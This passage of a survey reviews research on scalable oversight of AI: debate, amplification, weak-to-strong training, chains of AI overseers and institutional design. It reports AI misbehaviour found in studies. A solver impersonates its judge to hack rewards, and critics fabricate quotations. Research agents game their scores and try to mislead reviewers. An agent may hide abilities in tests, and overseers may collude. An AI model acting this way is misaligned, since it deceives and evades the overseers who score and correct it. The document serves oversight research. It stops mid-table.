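In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tried to identify when debate helps a judge from whom no information is hidden. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem. Another copy of the model, the critic, says whether it agrees with the solution and why, and the two then exchange further arguments. A weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison case, called open consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

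The problems were 976 programming-contest tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out the rule that changes one coloured grid into another. The debaters solved 61–74% of the problems when working alone, and the judges solved 13–65%. A later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), added contest mathematics.

The table gives each judge's macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. Accuracy can overstate the skill of a judge who approves everything. If 60.8% of the solutions are right, such a judge has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

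| Task | Debater / judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
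| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

On logic, and on code for the larger Qwen pair, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points (hundredths on this scale). Plain accuracy improved less, by 8 to 11 percentage points, mostly because the share of wrong solutions that judges approved was 7 to 10 percentage points lower with debate. Part of the Qwen result depended on the wording of the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions, the gain over consultancy on code fell from 14 points to 7.3.

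Debate had no clear effect for the other two pairs on code. On maths it beat consultancy by 15.5 points for the larger Qwen pair and 6.4 for gpt-oss, but these gains overstate debate's benefit because those judges did worse after hearing a consultant than when they saw only the answer. Compared with judging the answer alone, the larger Qwen pair gained 4.9 points on maths with debate, gpt-oss gained nothing, and the smallest judge lost 5 points.

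Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the lone judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them. On code, neither condition held for the two critic–judge pairs that gained nothing. In a sample of its correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge had done its own checking in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish the rule.

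Even the judges that benefited may have checked less than this suggests. The larger Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Harder questions probably explain some of that drop, but Elasky and colleagues think much of what these judges do is rubber-stamping. A judge can gain a lot by deferring to a better-informed critic, but only if the critic is honest.

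The critic had little reason to mislead the judge, because it was free to agree with the proposer and hadn't been trained to win. One commenter objected that the method was assisted grading, not adversarial debate. That seems fair, and the result is better evidence for getting a second opinion than for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Further rebuttals didn't improve the verdicts, so a single critique gave the judge nearly all the benefit.

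### People and AI models judging the same kinds of claim

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate can change a judge's mind. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical subjects. For example, one pair concerns whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for research and gave up. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended an assigned statement in three turns of at most 100 words.

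The study had 507 human participants across five experiments. Each participant chose a statement, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. About half started with the wrong general belief about the subject, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. The table includes several AI judges that received no instruction about what to believe.

| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
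|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

After reading a debate, 21% of people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4% switched the other way. With a consultant, nearly equal numbers switched each way, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Relying on one persuasive adviser may therefore make a person much more confident without making them more accurate.

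The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker than the evidence that debate improved people's first answers. Final accuracy was 57.6% for the 92 people who judged these debates and 48.8% for the 80 who questioned a consultant, and with groups that small, the difference could easily be due to chance. The debate group also started with lower accuracy, so it had more room to improve.

The largest reported gain, from 45.8% to 65.3%, comes from hypothetical group votes. After collecting the answers, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and calculated how each group would have voted before and after the debate, giving more weight to more confident members. The weighted vote was right in 33 groups before the debate and 47 after. This compares the same groups at two times, not groups with individuals or debate with consultancy.

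Individual members of these groups improved by about 13 percentage points, and voting enlarged the gain. If three independent judges each improve from 45% to 58% accuracy, the accuracy of their majority vote rises from 42.5% to 61.9%, or about 19 points. Unweighted voting in the study produced almost exactly that gain, from 43.1% to 62.5%. Discussion was less useful in a separate experiment, where people who talked after reading a debate became more confident but their accuracy stayed at about 62–63%.

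The title's claim about AI models is too broad, since GPT-5.2 improved significantly. So did GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro in a version where the researchers instructed half of the AI judges to start from a true general belief and half from a false one. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.3% to 60.1%. But Claude Sonnet 4 gained nothing overall in that version, because debate made the copies given the true belief slightly more accurate and those given the false belief slightly less accurate. The instructions may have interfered with the test, because they told each model both to keep its assigned viewpoint and to abandon it for strong enough reasons.

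Voting did not significantly improve the accuracy of AI judges, even with seven of them. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. When consensus wasn't required, a judge who was alone in starting with the right answer abandoned it in 26% of cases, while a judge who was alone in starting with a wrong answer switched to the right one in 18%. By contrast, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven judges drawn from five different models. Those judges also had different personas, so it's unclear whether the variety of models or of personas helped.

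### Rhetoric that moves the verdict

A judge who learns from arguments can also be misled by how they sound. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using debates about four detective stories. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The judges hadn't read the stories, so they depended on the debaters' accounts.

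The researchers made 68 debates and, in all but four, rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies, or exploit *anchoring*, the tendency to give too much weight to the first information one receives. The rewritten side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Each of 369 participants judged one debate and could earn a bonus for naming the real culprit.

Rewriting one side moved verdicts towards it by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Rewriting one side instead of the other therefore shifted verdicts by about 17 points. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant alone. The study is evidence that such techniques work as a group, but it doesn't establish which works best.

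These examples were also selected. Liu and colleagues tried each rewritten debate on six AI models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away, so the average effect of unselected rhetoric could be smaller. But training would select rhetoric in a similar way, since a model trained to win would keep whatever worked on its judge.

Only 30% of people identified the altered side. They chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. People who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their choice were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who gave an explanation. Asking judges to look for such evidence might help, although people who look for it unprompted may simply be better judges.

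Liu and colleagues also report that accuracy was 63% when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the order was fixed within each story, with that side speaking first in two stories and second in the other two. The gap could be an effect of speaking order, but it could equally be because the two stories in which that side spoke first were easier to solve.

### Why the results differ

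These studies conflict less directly than their titles suggest. Liu and colleagues didn't record what people believed before the debate or compare debate with consultancy. Debate could improve judges' accuracy overall and still let a skilled speaker win some cases unfairly.

Whether the judge is human or AI can't explain all the differences. AI judges gained 28 percentage points in accuracy in Khan's experiments, and some gained in Carro's. What the judge already knew seems to matter more. A judge who hasn't read a story starts near 50% and can learn something from every genuine quotation. Carro's AI judges had probably met the relevant facts in training, and when they started at 85% or 90%, their accuracy could rise only a little but fall a lot. But this doesn't explain why Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to below chance. It may have been too weak to evaluate the arguments, which would fit the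 smallest Qwen judge's poor results.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap between debater and judge is moderate. Their human judges do not fit this explanation well, since they presumably had the largest gap and still improved. Lacking information may affect a judge differently from lacking ability, because a person who knows nothing about supersonic aircraft can still notice that one debater keeps avoiding the other's point.

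Checking quotations probably helps too. In the hidden-story experiments, a dishonest debater could choose misleading passages but couldn't invent one. Judges in the detective and science debates had no such protection. But the experiments with checked quotations also hid the text from the judge, so comparing them with the others can't show how much of the benefit came from the checked quotations and how much from new information.

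Training debaters to win could help or harm the judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to debate questions about stories against copies of themselves. Their AI judge became more accurate, but it did not when they trained a lone consultant to persuade. Carro and colleagues used debaters without this training, so their debates may have been weaker than they could have been. But training might instead reward behavior that harms the judge, and the detective study gives examples.

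### Training with an AI judge

Reward training needs verdicts on more outputs than people can read, so the judge is usually a model. The fact that debate improves human judges therefore doesn't guarantee that it will work in automated training. In the most direct test so far, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge never saw the official answers, which the researchers reserved for measuring how often the trained model was right.

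When the model trained without a critic, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. This is *reward hacking*, where a model learns to exploit errors in its scoring. The model inserted text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and did so about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. With debate, the model also trained as a critic that received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the accuracy of the model's solutions didn't collapse.

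Debate raised the solver's peak accuracy modestly, from 72.6% without a critic to 74.7% with one. The solver reached 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it for matching the official answers, so debate closed 45% of the gap between that figure and the no-critic result. Kenton and colleagues reasonably consider the lasting stability more important, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

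They had to restrict the critic to get this result. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote increasingly long critiques and won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they could also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues expect that debate training will normally lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters.

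The critic behaved worse when the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations and wrote false accusations in capital letters, and the judge often believed the critic. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and restored the solver's accuracy to nearly its level with the stronger judge. Rebuttals may therefore be useful in training even though they didn't change the verdicts in Elasky's experiments, where nobody had trained the critic to win.

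Kenton and colleagues also instructed the solver to give wrong answers, and training overrode the instruction. This is a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive might be much harder to correct. They also found that a critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the *correct* verdict improved only slowly, even though the same model could learn to recognise correct solutions. This matters because a critic that finds an error is of limited use if the judge won't accept its explanation.

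Before using debate in automated training, a developer should therefore test the particular judge and critic on problems with known answers, and repeat the test as training changes the critic. A rising reward can't replace this test, because the reward also rose for the solver that had learned to impersonate its judge. Where no answer key exists, as with a research plan, the developer could test the judge only on related problems. Kenton and colleagues expect a persuasive bad argument to be harder to recognise in such cases than in mathematics.

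## Amplification and chains of AI overseers

In debate, an opponent helps the judge find mistakes. Other methods of scalable oversight give the overseer AI assistants, or use her judgements to train a model that becomes better than she is. Developers could repeat these methods, so that each system people trust helps them oversee the next, more capable one.

Suppose a hospital's surgical robot runs on a million-line program, and the hospital needs to know whether the robot could ever cut after the surgeon releases the pedal. A careful programmer can answer this for 1,000 lines, but she can't review the whole program alone.

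### Splitting the question

*Amplification* strengthens the programmer by splitting the question into easier ones that AI assistants can answer. Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 to repeat this in a loop, which they called iterated amplification:

1. The programmer checks many sections of 1,000 lines, and a model trains to imitate her answers.
2. She takes a section of 10,000 lines, gives a tenth of it to each of ten copies of the model, and combines their reports into one answer.
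3. A new model trains to imitate the answers that she and her assistants reach together, until it can handle 10,000 lines alone.
4. Copies of the new model become her assistants, and she moves on to 100,000 lines.

One more turn of the loop brings her to the whole program, although she never reads more than ten reports at a time.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, explain that this might be safe because everything the new model can do comes from human supervision. They also point out that the method assumes a model learns its abilities and its good behaviour in the same process. Today's models get most of their abilities earlier, when they learn to predict huge amounts of text. A model that imitates the programmer may therefore know a great deal that she never taught it, which brings back the problem of informed oversight.

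Amplification also works only if people can split a question into parts, and a dangerous fault may not lie in any one part. For example, one section of the program might record the blade's speed in millimetres per second while another reads the number as centimetres per second, though each section is correct by itself. The assistants could report each section's units, but only if the programmer thought to ask.

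She could have them check combinations of sections instead. A million lines make 1,000 sections, which form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. She could skip most of these combinations, because most sections of a well-designed program are unrelated. That would be reasonable for accidental faults, but someone hiding a fault would put it where reviewers expect no connection.

### Getting help with the scoring

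In recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and others also proposed in 2018, assistants help a person evaluate work. Overman and Bayati describe both this method and amplification as splitting a hard evaluation into parts that people can supervise. Amplification trains a model to imitate the programmer's team, while recursive reward modelling trains it on reward, so the model can discover ways of reviewing code that nobody on the team would have thought of.

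Suppose a developer trains a model to review the robot's program. To score a review, she uses one assistant that writes tests and another that looks for mistakes in the review. She trained both earlier by scoring their work on these narrower jobs, with help from simpler assistants where she needed it.

This assumes that helping to judge a piece of work is easier than doing the work. Elasky and colleagues cite experiments that partly support this. Critiques by AI models helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics sometimes invented problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was also harder to criticise, so it isn't clear that critics will improve as fast as the work gets harder to criticise.

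Errors can also compound from one level to the next. Suppose the test-writing assistant has learned that the programmer likes to see tests pass, so it avoids awkward cases. The reviewing model then earns reward for approving code that passes those tests. If the reviewing model later helps score a system that writes programs, that system learns to ignore awkward cases too, and the programmer's mistake affects every program it writes.

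### Learning from a weaker teacher

In weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong model trains directly on a weaker supervisor's labels and can become more accurate than the supervisor. This is possible because the labels only have to draw out an ability the strong model already has.

For example, suppose a small model labels 10,000 pieces of old code as safe or dangerous, and 80% of the labels are correct. A large model that has already learned from vast amounts of code trains on these labels, then reviews the robot's program. If the 2,000 wrong labels follow no pattern, they largely cancel out, and the large model mostly learns the real difference between safe and dangerous code.

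In 2023, Collin Burns and others tested whether strong models could outperform their weak supervisors. According to Dung and Mai, they found that strong models could, though not on every task. The effect was stronger when training encouraged the strong model to favour its own predictions.

The method fails if the supervisor's mistakes are easy to learn. If the small model labels all code from well-known libraries as safe, the large model can match the labels better by copying this rule, as the human simulator does in the vault example. Human mistakes follow patterns too, but not necessarily the same ones as a small model's. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* predicts that AI agents will make mistakes that don't resemble human ones, so success with a small model as supervisor may not carry over to human supervisors.

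### The arithmetic of a chain

*Nested oversight* is a chain in which each trusted system oversees a somewhat more capable one. People check model 1, which helps check model 2, and so on. No overseer has to check a system far more capable than itself, but every check has to work, because people can't rely on an untrustworthy model 2 to check model 3.

If each of four links works 90% of the time and their failures are independent, the chain works about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). A chain of ten such links works about 35% of the time. For a chain of four to work 90% of the time, each link would have to work about 97.4% of the time.

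Backup overseers could make each link more reliable. For example, three overseers who each miss 10% of problems could check every link, which would then fail only if all three missed the same problem.

| How the failures are related | Chance that all four links hold |
|---|---|
| All failures are independent | 99.6% |
| The three overseers at a link always fail together, but the links are independent | 66% |
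| All twelve overseers always fail together | 90% |

Backup overseers within a link are useless if they make the same errors as the overseer they back up. When different links share errors, the chain is more likely to succeed, because the failures happen on the same occasions instead of being spread over more of them. But on those occasions every overseer approves a dangerous system, so people get no warning.

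Using a different method at each link, or several at once, wouldn't necessarily make failures independent. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques, including debate, amplification and weak-to-strong generalisation, and tentatively concluded that the techniques could fail under many of the same conditions, such as a sudden jump in what AI systems can do.

### How far AI overseers share mistakes

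*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer. On one set of multiple-choice questions, pairs drawn from 71 models agreed about 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable.

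Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculated how much this weakens a panel of AI judges. Each judge had to say which of two answers was better, and the researchers compared its errors with those of the other judges. A correlation of 0 means that errors are independent, and 1 means that the judges always err together. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, they carry about as much evidence as

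*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent judges. Ten judges based on five openly available models had a correlation of about 0.21, which makes them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges.

The most capable models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were right 91–93% of the time on a general test. Their error correlation was 0.56, so together they were worth about 1.4 independent judges. On a dataset about safety, their average accuracy was 71%, while their majority vote was 68% accurate. With only 300 pairs of answers, that difference could be chance, but voting clearly didn't help much.

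When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones, the judges' errors became more independent, and the equivalent number of independent judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8 on the general test. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three models from different companies, so greater independence is useful only if the extra judges are accurate enough.

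Some apparent shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, since accurate judges will all disagree with a wrong key. Hossain and colleagues randomly changed up to 10% of the labels and found that the correlation among the ten weaker judges barely changed. But those judges made many mistakes, and a faulty key could account for much more of the correlation among judges that are wrong only 8% of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models shared errors with a different kind of AI judge. It lists disagreement among the human raters and similarities in training as possible causes, but its data couldn't separate them.

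Even if part of the correlation is spurious, the rest could weaken a chain considerably. Suppose a chain has four links with two overseers at each, and every overseer misses 10% of problems. If their errors are independent, both overseers at a link miss a problem 1% of the time and the chain works 96% of the time. With a correlation of 0.56, both miss it 6% of the time and the chain works only 78% of the time.

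### Favouritism and collusion

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to mark another's. The judge gave credit for wrong answers that matched its own, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected their correct answers whenever its own were wrong. This is a serious problem for nested oversight, where the system under review is always more capable than its overseer. Training on such a judge's scores would penalise the stronger model for answering correctly where the judge is mistaken.

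This can happen without the judge deliberately favouring anyone. In collusion, by contrast, the overseers would knowingly approve work that their principals would reject. Good test results would then give no protection if the overseers could recognise the tests. Copies of one model might collude without communicating, since each could work out what the others would do.

Measurements of shared mistakes can't show how likely overseers are to collude. Using models from different companies makes it harder for them to coordinate, but provides less protection if the models have learned similar goals. People can also reward an overseer for exposing another overseer's false approval, as debate does. That works only if the reward matters more to the overseer than what it would gain by colluding.

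### Measuring nested oversight

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight depends on the gap in ability. They had language models play four games, in which an overseer tries to stop an attacker from getting past it. Each model received one rating as an overseer and another as an attacker, on the Elo scale used in chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

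1 ÷ (1 + 10^((attacker's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400)).

An overseer rated 400 points below the attacker therefore wins 1 game in 11, or 9%.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They assumed that a model below some level can't play a game properly, and that above some higher level extra ability makes no difference, as with perfect players of noughts and crosses. They modelled skill at the game as rising in a straight line between those levels. From the fitted lines, they calculated how often nested oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

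| Game | What the overseer has to do | Calculated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, find the hidden killer before the killer eliminates too many of them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue opposing sides | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that another model has hidden in a working program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

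Debate's 51.7% success rate is hardly better than chance, since a judge who tosses a coin is right 50% of the time. Elasky and colleagues describe this rate as the highest of the four games, but random play almost never succeeds in the other three.

The games differed in whether overseers or attackers gained more from greater general ability. In Debate and Wargames, overseers improved while attackers stayed about the same. In Mafia, both improved, but overseers improved faster. In Backdoor Code, attackers improved much faster than overseers, mainly because stronger models were more likely to write a hidden fault that worked. Working faults written by stronger models weren't harder to detect than those written by weaker ones.

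#### How many links to use

Adding links narrows the gap each overseer faces but gives the chain more chances to fail, so the best number of links balances these effects. The following example uses invented numbers, but the calculation follows Engels and colleagues. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an attacker of equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to both overseeing and attacking skill. The target is a system 800 points above the first overseer in general ability.

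| Links | Gap in general ability at each link | Chance that each link holds | Chance that the chain holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Four links are best. If the target is only 400 points above the first overseer, the best chain has two links and works 58% of the time. If the target is 1,600 points above, the best chain has eight links and works 11% of the time. In this example, a wider gap needs more links of the same quality, so the chance of success shrinks even though the developers choose the best number of links.

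Adding links to the chain helps only if the overseer starts with an advantage. If an attacker of equal general ability is at least as good at the game, each extra link is another contest the overseer will probably lose, so a single link is best. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend designing oversight tasks that favour the overseer from the start and in which overseers gain more from extra ability than attackers do.

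They also consider developers who have to succeed again with every new generation of AI. If each attempt has a 10% chance of permanent failure, people are more likely than not to have lost control by the seventh.

The percentages are extrapolated from experiments that tested one link at a time, with models that researchers had told to play the attacker. The calculation multiplies the links' success rates as if their failures were independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between real links could make errors compound or fade, and they didn't study debaters who collude to deceive the judge. Winning one of these games also doesn't make the next system trustworthy. An overseer might stop a model from escaping without giving anyone a reason to let that model oversee its successor. The study is most useful for showing which quantities matter, and the success rates could be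 very different in real use.

### AI agents that search for better oversight

AI could also improve the methods of oversight. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to do weak-to-strong training. Wen, Qiu and colleagues give the full account in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*.

The strong model had to learn which of two chatbot replies was better, using only labels from a much weaker model. A method's score was the fraction it recovered of the gap between the weak model's accuracy and the accuracy the strong model would reach with correct labels. If those accuracies are 60% and 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 75% scores 0.75.

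Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents, which could propose ideas, run experiments and share their findings, reached 0.97 after five days and a total of 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. They did much better when each began with a different research direction. Otherwise, they soon settled on similar ideas. A similar lack of diversity weakens panels of AI judges.

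The score of 0.97 probably overstates the progress. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could try many random variations of a method and keep the luckiest. Some also extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing a single test answer and seeing whether the score rose. On coding problems, agents ran the code to find out whether it worked, which avoided the problem of learning from a weak teacher. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks, but Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

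Tests on other tasks are better evidence that the agents found a real improvement. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where the human result was about half that. Another leading method scored 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on coding.

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78 in the original experiment. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which could have been due to chance. The method uses the strong model's own opinions to estimate which of the weak model's labels are wrong, and the opinions the researchers measured in Sonnet 4 were too weak to help. They suspect that a better way of eliciting those opinions would have worked.

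The experiment shows that AI agents can quickly search for better oversight methods when someone can score the results reliably. People overseeing a system beyond their understanding lack a reliable way to do this. In the experiment, the researchers had correct answers for scoring every method, and Opus 4.6 was far more capable than the "strong" model it was helping to train. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train agents to judge research that has no known correct answers. The agents would then rely on a method whose success nobody could measure directly on the new task.

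### AI agents that correct other models' behaviour

A second experiment tried automated research on ten kinds of misbehaviour that developers already test for, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported it in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) and later narrowed the paper's title to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

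For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, apply it to a small model for about half an hour, and receive a score based on three to five public tests. The agents couldn't see the test questions and had to describe each method before seeing its results. Another copy of Opus 4.8 checked their code for forbidden shortcuts.

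The score measured how much of the gap to a perfect result the method closed. Anthropic reports scores from 26% to 96% across the ten failures. The leading methods also beat the untrained models on a test the agents didn't know about, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. These results are stronger evidence than a high score on the tests the agents were optimizing for.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas, which covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the safety researchers had at most eight hours each and couldn't test or revise their proposals, while the agents kept the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues reasonably don't treat this as a direct comparison.

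#### A weaker model training a stronger one

The most relevant test for nested oversight used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of the somewhat stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 wrote training data and tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution used around 2,400 examples and scored 65% for good behaviour on the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

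The gap in ability was small. Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The early version had also received some training in good behaviour. The 65% comes from Petri, an automated audit that simulates difficult conversations, and Sonnet 5 was choosing its solutions to do well on that audit. The agents in the experiments with small models hadn't optimised for Petri, so it was a more independent check there. This result makes it plausible that one link of a chain can work for known faults, but it doesn't show how a longer chain or a wider gap in ability would turn out.

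#### Who checks the agents

A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. In ten, agents imitated the format of the tests in their training data, and in eight they tried to mislead the system that reviewed their proposals. None of the methods that the paper reports as successes came from a confirmed case.

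The monitor was Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents. If it shares their blind spots or is lenient toward copies of itself, the true rate of cheating could be higher. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its attempts to cheat in its reasoning, but warns that this might not be true of later models. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

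The study shows that AI can help correct faults faster when people know how to measure them. If a fault is new or very rare, there may be no test for it, so the agents have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to predict which faults the next generation will have from what happened in earlier ones. They also expect progress to slow when faults appear only after an agent has worked for days, because each experiment would take much longer than half an hour. They worry that capabilities, where feedback is easier to get, may then improve faster than alignment.

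## Institutions for overseers who know only part

Better methods may let overseers judge more, but companies already use agents that nobody fully understands, so institutions have to work with the overseers they have. They can decide which facts those overseers need, which actions must wait for approval, and who bears the loss when someone misses a problem. Economists have studied such choices for decades, because a company's owners usually know less about its work than their employees do.

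### Who decides when the boss knows less

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish the right to decide from actual control over decisions. A hospital board that can reject any new procedure has *formal authority*. The chief physician has *real authority* whenever the board approves her proposal because it doesn't know enough to prefer anything else.

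Suppose the board works out for itself which procedure it prefers in 20% of cases, and the physician works out her own choice in 90%. The board then makes the decision in 20% of cases and follows her in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. In the other 8%, nobody knows enough to propose a change. If the board studied harder and reached 50%, it would follow her in only 45% of cases. But she would have less reason to do research if the board often overrode her choice. If her own rate dropped to 60% as a result, nobody would know enough to propose a change in 20% of cases.

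In this model, a bad proposal is worth zero to the board, so approving proposals it hasn't studied is a sensible default. But a bad proposal from a powerful AI agent may do great harm. If a good proposal is worth 1 and a bad one is worth −9, the board should approve unstudied proposals only if more than 90% of them are good.

The board might hire a supervisor to find out more, but the supervisor could side with the person she supervises. In Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), the supervisor sometimes finds evidence that the agent would like to keep from the principal, which she can hide but not forge. If the robot's manufacturer would save $1 million by keeping a fault secret, it can offer the physician up to $1 million in consulting work to say nothing. The hospital therefore has to make reporting worth at least as much to her, unless it can make such favours difficult to give.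 It's much less clear what the equivalent payment would be for an AI overseer.

### What tests, limits and rewards can achieve

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies this kind of economics to AI agents whose goals and abilities are unknown. Its starting point is that a reward, like a verdict, can depend only on what the evaluator can identify about the act and the situation. If she can identify neither, rewards can't improve the agent's behaviour, but if she can identify both exactly, she can get what she wants by setting a reward for every act in every situation.

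They also examine the common policy of testing a model and then deciding what to let it do. As in Mahran's theory, an agent can hide an ability but can't fake one. In an example that follows their model, with invented numbers, a hospital uses a robot to make a cut, and the right depth is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 mm. The hospital's loss is the square of the error. A basic robot can reach 8 mm and tends to cut 1 mm too deep. An advanced one can reach 10 mm and tends to cut 4 mm too deep. If the hospital knew which robot it had, it would let the basic one use its full 8 mm and limit the advanced one to 6 mm.

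Under that policy, the advanced robot does better by performing like the basic one in tests, because it then gets the looser limit. The hospital can prevent this only if its limits never get tighter as test results improve. If the two robots are equally likely, its best choice is a single limit of about 7.1 mm regardless of the test result, so the test is useless. If the advanced robot were instead the better behaved of the two, the hospital could do as well as if it knew everything. Testing before deployment therefore works best if more capable systems have better goals, which is an optimistic assumption.

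The paper then adds a monitor that is weaker than the agent and may be biased. Suppose the monitor can see how far the robot's preferences differ from the hospital's, but wants every cut to be 1 mm too deep. The table applies the paper's formulas to three powers that the hospital could give the monitor.

| The monitor's power | Average loss if the robot has no bias | Average loss if it prefers to cut 3 mm too deep |
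|---|---|---|
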